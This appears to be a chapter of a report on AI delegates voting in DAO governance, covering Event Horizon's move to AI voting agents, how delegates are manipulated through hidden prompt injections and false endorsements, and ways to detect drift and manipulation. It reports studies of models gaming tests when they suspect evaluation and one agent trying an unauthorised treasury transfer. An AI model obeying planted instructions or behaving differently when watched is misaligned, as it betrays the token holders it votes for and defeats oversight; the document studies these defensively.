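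*Event Horizon Proposal Review*, which the security firm OpenZeppelin wrote before the binding vote, warned that the code that counted the pool's votes ran off-chain, where nobody outside the team could inspect it, and that the committee might have only 24 hours to notice a bad vote and gather three signatures. OpenZeppelin thought that the worst case, apart from a compromised account, was Event Horizon acting in bad faith and casting votes "contrary to how they promised". The review did not consider what should happen if Event Horizon sincerely came to believe that its promise meant something else, and the committee, which could veto single votes, was not designed to handle that.

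### From pass holders to agents

In a mid-term report, Event Horizon said the pool averaged 10 to 15 voters per proposal in the first six months, compared with an original estimate of a few thousand. In early 2025, someone used Sybil tactics in a vote that drew about 30 participants, which Event Horizon blamed on an overly lenient identity check.

It responded by moving all voting to AI agents. A user answered a few questions in less than two minutes and got an agent that would vote according to those preferences until told otherwise. The team also began to block VPNs, look for clusters of agents at one internet address, and read users' conversations with their agents for signs that one person was running several agents. It acknowledged that these changes centralized control, but considered that fair for a pool whose users had paid nothing for their votes.

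Turnout jumped to 96 votes in a February 2025 vote on a series of networking events, recorded in Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] Arbitrum Growth Circles Event Proposal*, and the mid-term report counted more than 150 agents. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, because a person voting by hand had to show up for each proposal, while an agent keeps voting whether or not its owner is still interested. If each agent belonged to a different person, the rise shows that many more people were willing to spend two minutes setting one up.

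### Why the operator thought its mandate was unchanged

In announcing the change, Event Horizon described its mandate as increasing the number of people who could have their voices heard. Its argument ran roughly as follows:

1. People vote only if their motivation exceeds the difficulty of voting.
2. The pool had raised motivation by giving each voter more power, but most people still found governance too much work.
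3. Agents remove most of that work.
4. An agent that votes as its owner would have voted expresses the owner's will, so it makes no difference who presses the button.
5. Agents therefore serve the original goal better than the original method did.

The premise about difficulty fits the evidence well, since extra voting power alone had attracted only about a dozen people. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Event Horizon argued that 1,000 agents representing 1,000 people with 95 percent accuracy would be clearly better than 10 people voting perfectly for themselves. That may be true, but the 95 percent was hypothetical. The team planned to judge accuracy by asking users after votes and by whether they kept using their agents. Continued use is weak evidence of satisfaction, since some Cardano delegators stayed with representatives who were inactive.

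The text of the mandate also supports a narrower reading. Besides more votes, the 2024 proposal promised new ideas. It described talented people who could add to the DAO's "collective cognition" and predicted that the pool would bring out thousands more minds and ideas. A two-minute questionnaire records a preference, but it is unlikely to produce an idea new to the DAO. Event Horizon was partly addressing this by developing agents that could comment on drafts and suggest changes. However, those comments would have come from a model, and the proposal had been about what people could contribute.

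So the mandate could mean either counting more preferences or involving more people in thinking about decisions. Manual voting had done both, which is why nobody needed to choose between them in 2024.

### The delegates' objections

In May 2025, the delegate L2BEAT asked the DAO to vote on the change. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* noted that the pool was the DAO's 19th-largest delegate, almost entirely because of the borrowed tokens. L2BEAT had supported the original loan and thought the agents were a good idea, but argued that they went beyond what the DAO had approved and needed its consent. The poll offered three options: accept the change and leave the loan at 7 million ARB (A), accept it and cut the loan to 100,000 (B), or end the loan (C).

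Many delegates who replied in the forum thread shared the complaint about consent. FranklinDAO objected that options A and B would reward "mandate drift". Another delegate feared that an exception for this pool would become the norm for others. Curia, which voted to end the loan, called the change a fundamental shift that the DAO had not yet ratified. SEEDGov asked who controlled the agents, since 187 were active but only 18 people had voted in December.

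Event Horizon's poor results were a separate objection, and would have been a reason to shrink the loan even if it had never used AI. In its voting recommendation, GFX Labs (2025) concluded that Event Horizon had not met its goal of bringing in small users, and that 7 million votes was too many for a speculative experiment. The DAO could lend more later if the agents proved useful.

Supporters of a larger loan mostly had practical concerns. One delegate thought a drop from 7 million to 100,000 would jeopardize the experiment and wanted options of 500,000 and 1 million. Others worried about the quorum, because Arbitrum was struggling to get enough votes for constitutional proposals and was about to consider lowering the requirement from 5 percent of votable tokens to 4.5 percent. A delegate estimated that removing the pool's votes would cancel about a quarter of the benefit of that change.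 Entropy agreed with cutting the loan but abstained because L2BEAT had not waited a week for the quorum vote to finish.

Event Horizon itself supported L2BEAT's proposal. It saw the cut as a temporary step while it prepared a larger plan for AI in Arbitrum's governance, and left the size of the loan to the delegates. In the mid-term report it had also offered to abstain from any contentious vote that its tokens were likely to decide.

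### The June 2025 vote

Option B won the poll, which closed on June 5. More than 3 percent of the votable supply took part, according to an update in the thread, and the group holding the tokens for the DAO began returning 6.9 million ARB to the treasury. The pool kept 100,000 ARB, about 1.4 percent of its former voting power. L2BEAT had chosen that amount so that Event Horizon would remain a meaningful delegate but could not swing a vote.

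Event Horizon's own pool supported the cut by a wide margin.

| Option | Votes in Event Horizon's pool |
|---|---|
| A: keep 7 million ARB | 25 |
| B: reduce to 100,000 ARB | 189 |
| C: end the loan | 3 |
| Abstain | 1 |

Almost 87 percent of the 218 votes were for giving up most of the pool's power. The agents might have had no interest in keeping power for themselves, or they might have repeated advice from the forum discussions they had been reading, where most delegates favored option B and their own operator had endorsed the proposal. Users might also have told them how to vote. The tally isn't enough to determine which explanation is right or how accurately the agents represented their owners.

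The pool continued to vote, but with far less power. Event Horizon's *[ARBITRUM] AGV* (2025) records 385 votes in a council election that closed on December 3, 2025. If the loan was still 100,000 ARB, each of those votes directed about 260 tokens, compared with roughly 43,000 at the time of the mid-term report. Participation rose even though each vote counted for much less. This only partly supports Event Horizon's view that difficulty had been the larger obstacle, because agents created months earlier would have voted again without any effort from their owners.

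### Which parts were interpretive drift

Event Horizon's mandate was a proposal, but it served as the pool's charter, so the definition of interpretive drift applies to it. Between the launch of the agents and the June poll, the text stayed the same, but the operator began to apply it differently. "Participation" had meant people voting on proposals, and it came to include agents voting based on people's stated preferences.

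Event Horizon announced the change publicly, but only the DAO could decide what the loan was for, so the change was not an authorized reinterpretation. It was not a correction either. Event Horizon could fairly say that it had misjudged why people don't vote, but that mistake was not about what the mandate meant. Someone could accept everything it had learned about voters and still hold that the loan was meant for people to do the voting themselves.

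The other events fall outside the definition. The Sybil incident was an attack on the pool, not a new reading of the mandate, although it gave the operator a reason to adopt one. Low turnout was a failure to reach the goal. The June vote was in effect an amendment, since the DAO accepted the agents and set new terms. The pool's use of agents after that date was therefore no longer drift. Some delegates who complained of "mandate drift" meant all of these things together.

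Nobody showed that a model had drifted, but one change could have caused drift. The agents at first considered only their owners' preferences and the proposal, and later also received the forum debate. Finding out whether this altered their votes would have required running the same agents on the same proposals with and without the debate. The public summaries of the pool's votes can't show whether an agent's reading has changed. For example, the summary Event Horizon posted for a plan to diversify the treasury covers the reasons of nine voters, at most two of whom objected, yet it records the pool's vote as "against". Voters who gave no reason may explain the mismatch.

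## Manipulating an AI delegate

Interpretive drift can be unintentional, but people who want a proposal to pass also have a reason to manipulate an AI delegate's vote. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, Buterin warned in September 2025 that if a project lets an AI allocate funding, people will plant demands for money wherever they can.

### Manipulation and persuasion

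Trying to change a delegate's vote is not wrong in itself. Suppose an engineer writes in the payments DAO's forum that the firm chosen for the software audit missed serious flaws in its last three reviews, and links to the evidence. If the claim is true, a delegate that planned to support the audit should reconsider.

Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change a delegate's vote without giving it a good reason under its mandate. A hidden instruction to vote yes is manipulation because an order from a proposal's author is not a reason. A false claim that a respected member supports the proposal looks like a reason only until the delegate learns that it is false. Someone who repeats the claim in good faith misleads the delegate without manipulating it, although the effect on the vote may be the same.

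What counts as a good reason depends on the delegate's mandate. A true report that 80 percent of members want to sponsor the conference should matter to a delegate that is supposed to follow majority opinion, but not to one that only decides whether the charter allows the sponsorship. If the report changes the second delegate's decision, that delegate has made a mistake, even though the report is true.

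Planting an instruction is a form of prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input so that the system treats it as an instruction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* explains that injection works when a system fails to separate trusted directives, such as governance rules, from untrusted content, such as retrieved documents. This separation can be especially hard in a DAO, because a proposal to amend the charter also consists of rules. A delegate at Sky, for example, has to evaluate a proposed Atlas edit but not obey it until voters approve it.

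A truthful proposal worded to suit a known model is a borderline case. Suppose the conference organizers know which model the delegate uses, test 50 accurate descriptions of the event on it, and submit the one it approves most often. People who apply for grants also write for their readers, so tailoring alone is not manipulation. If the chosen version succeeds because it explains what the workshop will teach, which the other drafts left vague, the organizers have given the delegate a better reason to approve. But if it contains the same information as the others and succeeds only because the model favors certain phrases, the vote depends on wording that gives the delegate no better reason to approve. Knowingly submitting that version is manipulation, even if every sentence in it is true.

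Organizers who choose a version by its score alone may not know why it worked. If the delegate would not approve a plain restatement of the same facts, the DAO cannot rely on its vote, whatever the organizers intended.

### Who can manipulate a delegate

Google DeepMind researchers classify attacks on agents by target, such as an agent's perception, its memory or the person supervising it, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*. A DAO may find it more useful to classify them by who carries them out, so it knows whose access to limit.

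| Who acts | What they control | Votes they could change |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal's author | The proposal and any documents it links to | Those of every delegate that reads the proposal |
| People in the discussion | Comments and poll answers | Those of delegates that take the discussion into account |
| The operator | The delegate's model, prompt and data | Any vote by that delegate |
| The model's supplier | Training and updates | Those of every delegate that uses the model |
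| A party running many agents | How much support or opposition there appears to be | Those of delegates that consider other people's opinions |

An AI delegate can ignore the forum, but it has to read the proposal, so a DAO cannot simply stop a proposal's author from reaching it. Publishing the delegate's instructions lets token holders check them, but it also makes this problem worse, because an author can use them to build a copy of the delegate and test proposals on it in private.

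An operator can change the model's instructions or cast a different vote without having to trick the model. Karim acknowledges in the write-up of Cybergov that an operator could forge the models' inputs, but argues that the public files would make this visible. The public runs are also numbered, which would show whether anyone had repeated a vote until they got the result they wanted. These records do not prevent conflicts of interest, such as when an operator requests a grant from the DAO in which its delegate votes. The Polkadot proposal *AI Delegate Conflict of Interest Detection Protocol* would have required AI-assisted delegates to detect such conflicts and step aside, but voters rejected it.

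A supplier could change votes at many DAOs by building a lean into its language model, without touching any delegate's prompt. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found a political lean in a language model that advised 29 percent of a German survey sample to vote for the far-right AfD, while an expert model recommended the party to 20 percent and only 15 percent reported voting for it. The lean may have come from the training data or from values the developer imposed. Only a deliberate lean would be manipulation, but token holders would have trouble telling whether a lean was deliberate.

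Someone who runs many agents can make an opinion look popular. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to false reports about their peers. After the reviewers judged harmless items safe, they received a message that other reviewers disagreed. On three sets of 40 items, GPT-5.4-mini changed 23, 12 and 5 judgments to "unsafe". Fewer than 10 percent of judgments changed when the peers were silent. False reports could therefore also turn a delegate against a good proposal.

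Agents can also argue with a delegate directly. In a voting experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), every model tested got other models to change their votes in more than half of its attempts. Some models may have changed their votes because the arguments were good, so this is evidence that models are easy to influence, but not necessarily that they are easy to manipulate.

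### Hall's two voting agents

Andrew Hall, a political scientist, tried the author's route on corporate ballots. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate* describes a personal delegate he built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Hall gave it his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence. He tested it on a Microsoft shareholder proposal requesting a report on how the company's AI could endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, for reasons Hall agreed with.

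Hall then hid a message in the proposal where the model could read it but people could not see it. The message contained an instruction to vote in favor and false claims that large investors and advisers supported the proposal. The delegate switched to recommending a vote in favor. Hall attributes the switch to the invented endorsements, but the message also included the instruction, so the test cannot separate their effects. Hall also notes that advanced models often, but not always, recognize such messages and object to them.

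The second agent imitated Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a proxy adviser (a firm that recommends how investors should vote at shareholder meetings). Hall wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, gave them to Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the model's recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right prompt, the recommendations matched on more than 90 percent of the proposals.

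Small changes to the agent's instructions, such as emphasizing long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders, noticeably changed how often it agreed with ISS. Hall also seems to have refined the prompt on the same proposals used to score it, which tends to raise the score. *Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) reports a lower rate, 75 percent, for a model given ISS's guidelines.

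The agent imitating ISS was harder to sway than a model without those instructions, which changed its recommendations in response to various rewordings. But Hall got the agent to reverse its vote on a proposal that Disney publish a quantitative report on its diversity efforts. The agent first opposed the proposal, as ISS had, but switched after Hall added a visible section that presented the subject as a priority for institutional investors and claimed that major asset managers supported such ideas. Hall concedes that the section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

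The two reversed votes come from a small demonstration on corporate ballots. Hall doesn't report how many attempts failed, so the results show that this kind of manipulation is possible but not how often it succeeds. Anthropic has since released newer models.

### Measurements with newer models

Several 2026 studies measure how often attacks succeed, although none tests a DAO delegate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with planted text. *INFUSE* (2026) runs prepared attacks on 19 models, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes attacks on agents doing legal work.

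| Study | What it counts | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Successful attempts | 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *INFUSE* | Attacked runs in which the model was compromised | 19.6% on average, up to 41.9% |
| *DTap*, legal work | Successful attacks | 9.5% to 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-5.2 |

The contest's success rates are low partly because they include every failed idea from hundreds of people. An attacker who can test attempts beforehand needs only one that works. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 63 percent (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). That attempt might still fail on the real delegate, whose instructions and background material might differ.

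Newer models are sometimes more resistant, but an operator can't assume that an upgrade will help. In *INFUSE*, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 12.6 percent. In the legal tasks, attacks still compromised GPT-5.4 about 58 percent of the time, only slightly less often than GPT-5.2. False reports about its peers also swayed GPT-5.4-mini more easily than the older GPT-4.1-mini on two of the three sets of items.

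An attack can also disrupt a delegate's work without compromising it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4 percent of runs in *INFUSE*, but the attacks reduced its score on the assigned tasks from 75.0 to 52.6 percent. A delegate that noticed something suspicious and abstained would still give an attacker part of what they wanted, because there would be one fewer vote against the proposal.

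*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) reports one of the few tests with a more recent model. Agents controlled a cryptocurrency wallet in a simulated market, and six of their ten tasks contained planted content. Claude Opus 5.5 resisted five of the six attacks, including a governance post asking it to transfer ownership of a treasury vault. A smaller Claude model tried to make the transfer, but a safety filter stopped it. Both models proposed sending money to a fake service that looked legitimate in the documentation. The test had only 20 runs, and Ghosh told the agents they were being tested, which may have made them more careful.

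Ghosh also had Claude Opus 5.5 review proposed transactions, including five in which an attacker would replace a contract's code after the review. The model approved two of the five when it saw only the request, and all five when it also saw an accurate simulation of the original code. A model could make this mistake even if it resisted every planted instruction. The Tornado Cash attacker exploited the same gap between review and execution.

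Gudiño-Rosero tested attacks on group decisions, using opinions from a British experiment on questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. Seven small models each summarized the views of a few participants after Gudiño-Rosero replaced one participant's opinion with a planted text. A text supporting the policy changed the summary to agreement 79.2 percent of the time when the original summary took no clear side, and 58 percent of the time when it opposed the policy. Evenly divided groups were therefore the easiest to sway, which is worrying for DAOs because an attacker gains most from changing a close vote.

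However, these rates probably overstate the effect of the planted texts. For one model, a detector removed more than 99 percent of them, but the share of shifted summaries fell only from 57.9 to 47.7 percent. Most of the remaining shifts must have had another cause, probably the model's difficulty counting opinions. Adding a structured list of the opinions and training the model to count them before writing reduced the rate to 20.2 percent. The complete defense also changed about 15 percent of summaries when there was no attack.

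### Attempts outside the laboratory

There appear to be no documented attempts to manipulate the model behind a live DAO delegate. The Sybil incident at Event Horizon involved fake voters and happened before the pool moved all voting to agents. Current delegates may have too little voting power to attract attackers. Cybergov's 200,000 DOT, for example, could rarely decide a vote on Polkadot. An attempt could also have gone unnoticed.

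People have tried to manipulate AI systems outside DAOs. *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) presents real résumés containing text meant to make AI screeners overrate the applicant. In August 2026, a Connecticut court sanctioned a plaintiff for hiding instructions to AI systems in legal filings, although the court did not use AI to review them (OECD, *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court*, 2026). The plaintiff responded by hiding more instructions, according to *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (Masnick, 2026).

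The best-known case involving cryptocurrency was a game. In November 2024, the creators of an AI agent called Freysa gave it control of a prize fund, told it never to release the money, and charged people for each message trying to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded, and its sender won about $47,000. The contest is mainly of historical interest because Freysa's model is now far out of date and its creators had invited the attacks.

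### Many delegates on one model

Manipulation becomes much more dangerous when many delegates use the same model. Suppose a proposal needs a majority to pass, and agents on one model cast 40 percent of the votes and would normally oppose it. The proposal would then need more than five sixths of the other votes. If one wording sways all the agents, it needs only a little more than one sixth.

Hall imagines a similar future for corporate votes, in which three AI systems control 80 percent of the votes that investors delegate. Companies and activists would then study the three systems instead of persuading millions of shareholders.

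Agents on the same model can vote differently because their instructions differ. The ISS imitation resisted rewordings that swayed a model without its instructions. Mandates that leave a lot to the model's judgment provide less protection. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that when a model had no opinion to defend, the weakest AI persuader's success rate was only 6.3 percentage points below the strongest's. Thousands of agents told only to "vote for good proposals" could therefore be easy to sway all at once.

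Using several models is the obvious remedy. Suppose the 40 percent is divided equally among four models, and a given wording has a 25 percent chance of swaying each one. If the models respond independently, an attacker who needs at least 30 of the 40 points has about a 5 percent chance of getting them, compared with 25 percent when all the agents share one model. The chance of swaying at least one model rises to 68 percent, but each model controls only 10 points.

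Real models are unlikely to be fully independent, but some of their weaknesses differ. The contest's organizers published 95 attacks that worked on a model called Qwen but on none of the closed models, although the organizers may have selected these attacks because they did not transfer. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Buterin favors an open market where anyone can contribute a model and a human jury can evaluate the models. This would encourage variety, but participants might still build most entries on the same few commercial models.

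### Claims of endorsement

Hall recommends instructing delegates to consider what a proposal would require and to discount claims about who supports it. This rule would address the false claims in both of Hall's reversals. It would be less useful against a planted instruction, since a model that has accepted the instruction may also ignore Hall's rule.

A blanket rule would also discard useful information. If a respected security firm has approved a proposal's code, a delegate should probably take that into account. DAOs can often check claims about who supports a proposal more easily than companies can, because many publish each delegate's votes. Software could look up whether a named delegate has voted for the proposal and give the model the result. The model would give no weight to claims that the software could not confirm.

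### Lobbying and bribing people

Human delegates can also be lobbied or bribed, and the market for votes at Arbitrum shows that some holders will sell their votes. Company shareholders already depend heavily on two firms of human advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis. ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* reports that about a quarter of US mutual funds rely entirely on ISS's recommendations when they vote, and that both firms sell consulting services to companies whose proposals they evaluate.

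Lee and Souther found that their model was more likely to disagree with ISS when a company disclosed that it had hired a governance consultant. They interpret this as consistent with companies influencing ISS's recommendations. Alternatively, companies with consultants may face more complicated proposals, which the model misjudges.

Someone who wants to bribe ten human delegates has to make ten deals, and any of the ten could report it. But a wording that sways one AI delegate may sway every other delegate on the same model without further effort. Once operators learn of the wording, they can correct all of those delegates, while people who took bribes may take them again.

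## Detecting drift and manipulation

Someone has to notice a faulty vote before operators can correct the delegate. The vote alone doesn't reveal a fault, because "against" looks the same whether the delegate applied the charter, misread it or followed a planted instruction. Every check therefore compares the vote with something else, and what it compares the vote with determines which faults it can find.

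| Check | What it compares | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cases | Old and new versions of the delegate on the same cases | Drift | Manipulation by a new proposal; mistakes both versions make |
| Rewording | Votes on two texts with the same content | Votes that depend on phrasing or planted text | False facts that appear in both texts |
| Second model | Models from two makers on the same proposal | A flaw or lean in one model | Flaws that both models share |
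| Planted proposals | The vote and an answer fixed in advance | Weakness to known attacks | New attacks; different behavior in tests |
| Replay | The published vote and new runs on the recorded inputs | A forged vote or an undisclosed change | Manipulated inputs, which produce the same vote again |
| Blind human review | The vote and people's own judgments | Faults that nobody predicted | Rare faults; mistakes that people also make |

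### Rerunning reference cases

The payments DAO's 200 reference cases can reveal drift only if someone reruns them at the right times. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen set of cases whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or the main documents change.

An operator may not know that anything has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change in the supplier's systems. Random variation could also explain a single failure. Kaplan (2026) cites a stronger case in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the mix of helpful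 and harmful behavior had flipped by the second test. A DAO should therefore also rerun its cases on a schedule, such as monthly.

The simplest measure of drift is the share of cases whose outcome changes between versions, which was 30 out of 200, or 0.15, in the earlier example. *RADE* (2026) proposes this statistic and warns that a change is not necessarily a failure, since the new outcome may be better. The statistic also misses changes in reasoning that leave the outcome the same. Suppose the old version opposes the conference because most of the money buys publicity, and the new version opposes it because it interprets the charter as forbidding all events. The two versions would disagree about a conference that consisted entirely of workshops. Recording which clause each version relied on and how it interpreted that clause would expose the difference.

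An upgrade can be unsafe even if it raises the average score, because the new model may fail on cases the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) studied such failures in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. For example, an older Qwen model correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while a newer one chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu tried several warning signals, such as the model's confidence, but none was best at predicting these failures across all tasks and updates. An operator therefore has to compare the versions case by case.

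Kaplan measured how small a shift such a test can detect. For two of the traits tested, Kaplan wrote 30 questions, worded each in six ways, and asked each model every version twice. The difference between the two rounds showed how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. The smallest shift this design could usually detect was between 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model and the trait. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the tested models rather than the AI that scored their answers, so adding questions helped more than a better scorer would have.

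Kaplan trained a model on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and tested how often it sought power or resources it did not need. When the model reasoned before answering, it was almost indistinguishable from a version trained only on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in a small model, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere, but a DAO should test its delegate with reasoning both on and off if the operator might ever shorten the reasoning to save money.

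An operator who knows all the reference cases could also tune the delegate to pass them. The DAO can guard against this by keeping some cases secret and adding new ones, but it then has to trust whoever holds the secret cases.

### Rewording a proposal or reducing it to plain content

To check whether phrasing influenced a vote, someone can reword the proposal without changing its content and run the delegate several times on each version. If the vote changes more often between versions than between reruns of the same version, it probably depends on the wording.

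This test is most useful if harmless rewording rarely changes a vote. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) gives some evidence that it rarely does. It presented three leading models with medical cases that involved an ethical choice. Paraphrasing a case changed their decisions no more often than repeating it did, while reversing what the patient wanted changed them much more often. That reversal is a useful control, because a model that ignored the text would also pass the paraphrase test. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) likewise found that rewording caused no reliable shift in four models, but warns that other rewordings might.

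A charter's wording may affect whether an AI judge finds that a delegate has complied with it. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked AI judges whether other agents had complied with a written policy, then reworded the policy in ways that three human annotators certified as equivalent. With four small models, the rewording changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the normal variation between reruns. Moving the exceptions into a separate section had the largest effect on three of the four. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond that variation. By comparison, switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all in the expected direction.

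Negating a question can also lead a model to give inconsistent verdicts on the same input, even when a signal inside the model barely changes. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), negation reduced the accuracy of the verdicts by 0.127, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but reduced the accuracy of the internal signal by only 0.024. Most DAOs cannot inspect a commercial model's internal activity, but they can ask both "Does the charter allow this?" and "Does the charter forbid this?" and send any contradiction to a person.

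A stricter version of the test reduces the proposal to a list of payments, recipients, conditions and effects of the code. This removes flattering language, hidden instructions and claims about who supports the proposal, such as the false endorsements in Hall's tests. However, a false claim that the organizers have run ten successful workshops would remain, so someone still has to check the facts.

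Rewriting a proposal in plain language can also introduce errors. *LexFlip* (2026) shows how replacing the French word *doit* ("must") with *peut* ("may") turns a legal duty into a choice, yet barely changes a similarity score based on shared words. If a proposal requires a contractor to return unspent money and the plain version only allows it, the delegate could reasonably vote differently on the two. People who prepare plain versions should check every duty, permission and exception against the original.

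### Asking a model from another maker

Two models from different makers are less likely to share a weakness to a particular wording, so a disagreement between them can be a sign of manipulation, but it can also mean that the question is hard. In MIT Media Lab's *Designing a Fair Curb-Use Policy*, part of a voting experiment, two models each chose eight times among five parking policies for a fictional city.

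| Model | Demand-based fees | Free access with reservations | Rotating zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

If each model had answered only once, the two would have agreed about 19 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.75). As far as the results show, nobody had manipulated either model, and the experiment lists no correct answer.

A DAO needs to know how often the two models disagree on ordinary proposals before it treats a disagreement as a warning sign. For example, a disagreement over a routine payment deserves attention if the models agree on 99 of 100 such payments, but a disagreement over a conference sponsorship is unremarkable if they disagree on half of those.

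The second model should read the original proposal, because if both models read the same cleaned version, both could miss something the cleaning left out. Even when the second model reads the original, agreement between the two is weak evidence that a reading is right, since models can favor the same side of an open question, as most did with the Thai bar-exam essays.

### Planting test proposals

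A planted proposal is a test for which the tester has decided the correct vote in advance. For example, the tester could take a real grant request, add a payment that the charter plainly forbids, and hide an instruction to vote in favor. A delegate that approves the proposal fails the test. Planted proposals can also expose a delegate that approves everything.

Submitting a test proposal to a real vote would be dangerous, since the contract would carry it out if it passed. It is safer to run the test through the delegate's normal software and stop the vote before the software signs it. Someone other than the operator should write the tests, because an operator who can recognize them could supply the right answers by hand.

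The delegate may recognize planted proposals too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation. A model that suspects a test may reject a planted proposal and still approve a similar real one. But the 96 percent figure does not show how often the model would suspect a DAO's planted proposals or act on that suspicion.

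Research on how much suspicion changes behavior gives mixed results:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that telling agents they were in a test made no significant difference. Telling them what it measured changed their success rates substantially, for better if the description was correct and for worse if it was wrong. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use.
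- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task, identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the older Fable 5.1 barely changed. peralice calls the results tentative.
- cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts. Anthropic gave little or no indication of how these choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

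A delegate could therefore do better or worse on planted proposals than on real ones. Changing model suppliers may not help for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within months.

A DAO can measure how well its delegate's model distinguishes tests from real proposals. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and newer models did better than older ones from the same maker. A DAO could show its delegate's model a similar mixture of real and planted proposals. If the model can't tell them apart, the delegate's votes on the planted ones are more likely to reflect its normal behavior. Realistic tests may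 be easier to create for a DAO than for general safety testing, because proposals often follow a template and a tester can change a single detail of a real one.

### Replaying a vote from its recorded inputs

In a replay, an outsider gives the recorded model the same instructions, charter, proposal and background material, and checks whether it produces the published vote. This can expose an operator who forged the vote or used a different model.

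The model's answers vary between runs, so one replay that differs from the published vote is weak evidence of a problem. Suppose the published vote was "for", but 20 replays all return "against". If the recorded setup supported the proposal at least 14 percent of the time, 20 straight votes against would occur less than 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.049). The record is then probably incomplete or false, or the supplier has changed the model since the vote.

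Replaying a vote with one item removed from the input can help detect manipulation by the proposal's author. A plain replay cannot, because the planted text is part of the recorded input and will have the same effect again. If the delegate supports the conference in nine of ten runs with a certain forum comment and in one of ten without it, the comment almost certainly influenced the vote. A person can then read the comment and decide whether it contains a good reason or only an instruction.

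Replay depends on trustworthy records. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that people should treat an agent's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted, and protect the systems that record them as critical to security. For a delegate, this means separate software should save the inputs before the model receives them, and the delegate should not have permission to edit the saved files. The operator also has to save the full text of anything the delegate retrieved, since a web page may change after the vote.

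### What hashes, secure hardware and proofs can establish

Several technologies can make these records harder to fake. Published hashes, like Cybergov's, reveal whether anybody has altered a file since the vote. Secure hardware can certify which program ran. A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a given answer from a given input, even to someone who cannot see the model.

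Hashes, hardware attestation and proofs can verify the computation, but not whether the model interpreted the text correctly. Suppose the conference organizers hide an instruction in their proposal and the delegate obeys it. The hashes still match the files, the hardware certifies the approved program, and the proof is valid, even though the vote was manipulated. The same checks would pass if no one had manipulated the model but it had misread "work that benefits the network" to include token buybacks. A proof also doesn't show that the input was complete, since an operator could leave out the one comment that exposed a false claim.

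These tools are still useful because they rule out some explanations. If a proof shows that the approved model produced the vote from the published files, investigators can stop asking whether the operator secretly replaced the model and focus on the input and how the model interpreted it.

### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Many AI delegates publish a reason with each vote, but the model generates that reason the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that it is what caused the vote. A delegate swayed by a false endorsement could write that it supports a conference because workshops attract developers. That benefit is real, so a reader would have no cause to suspect the endorsement.

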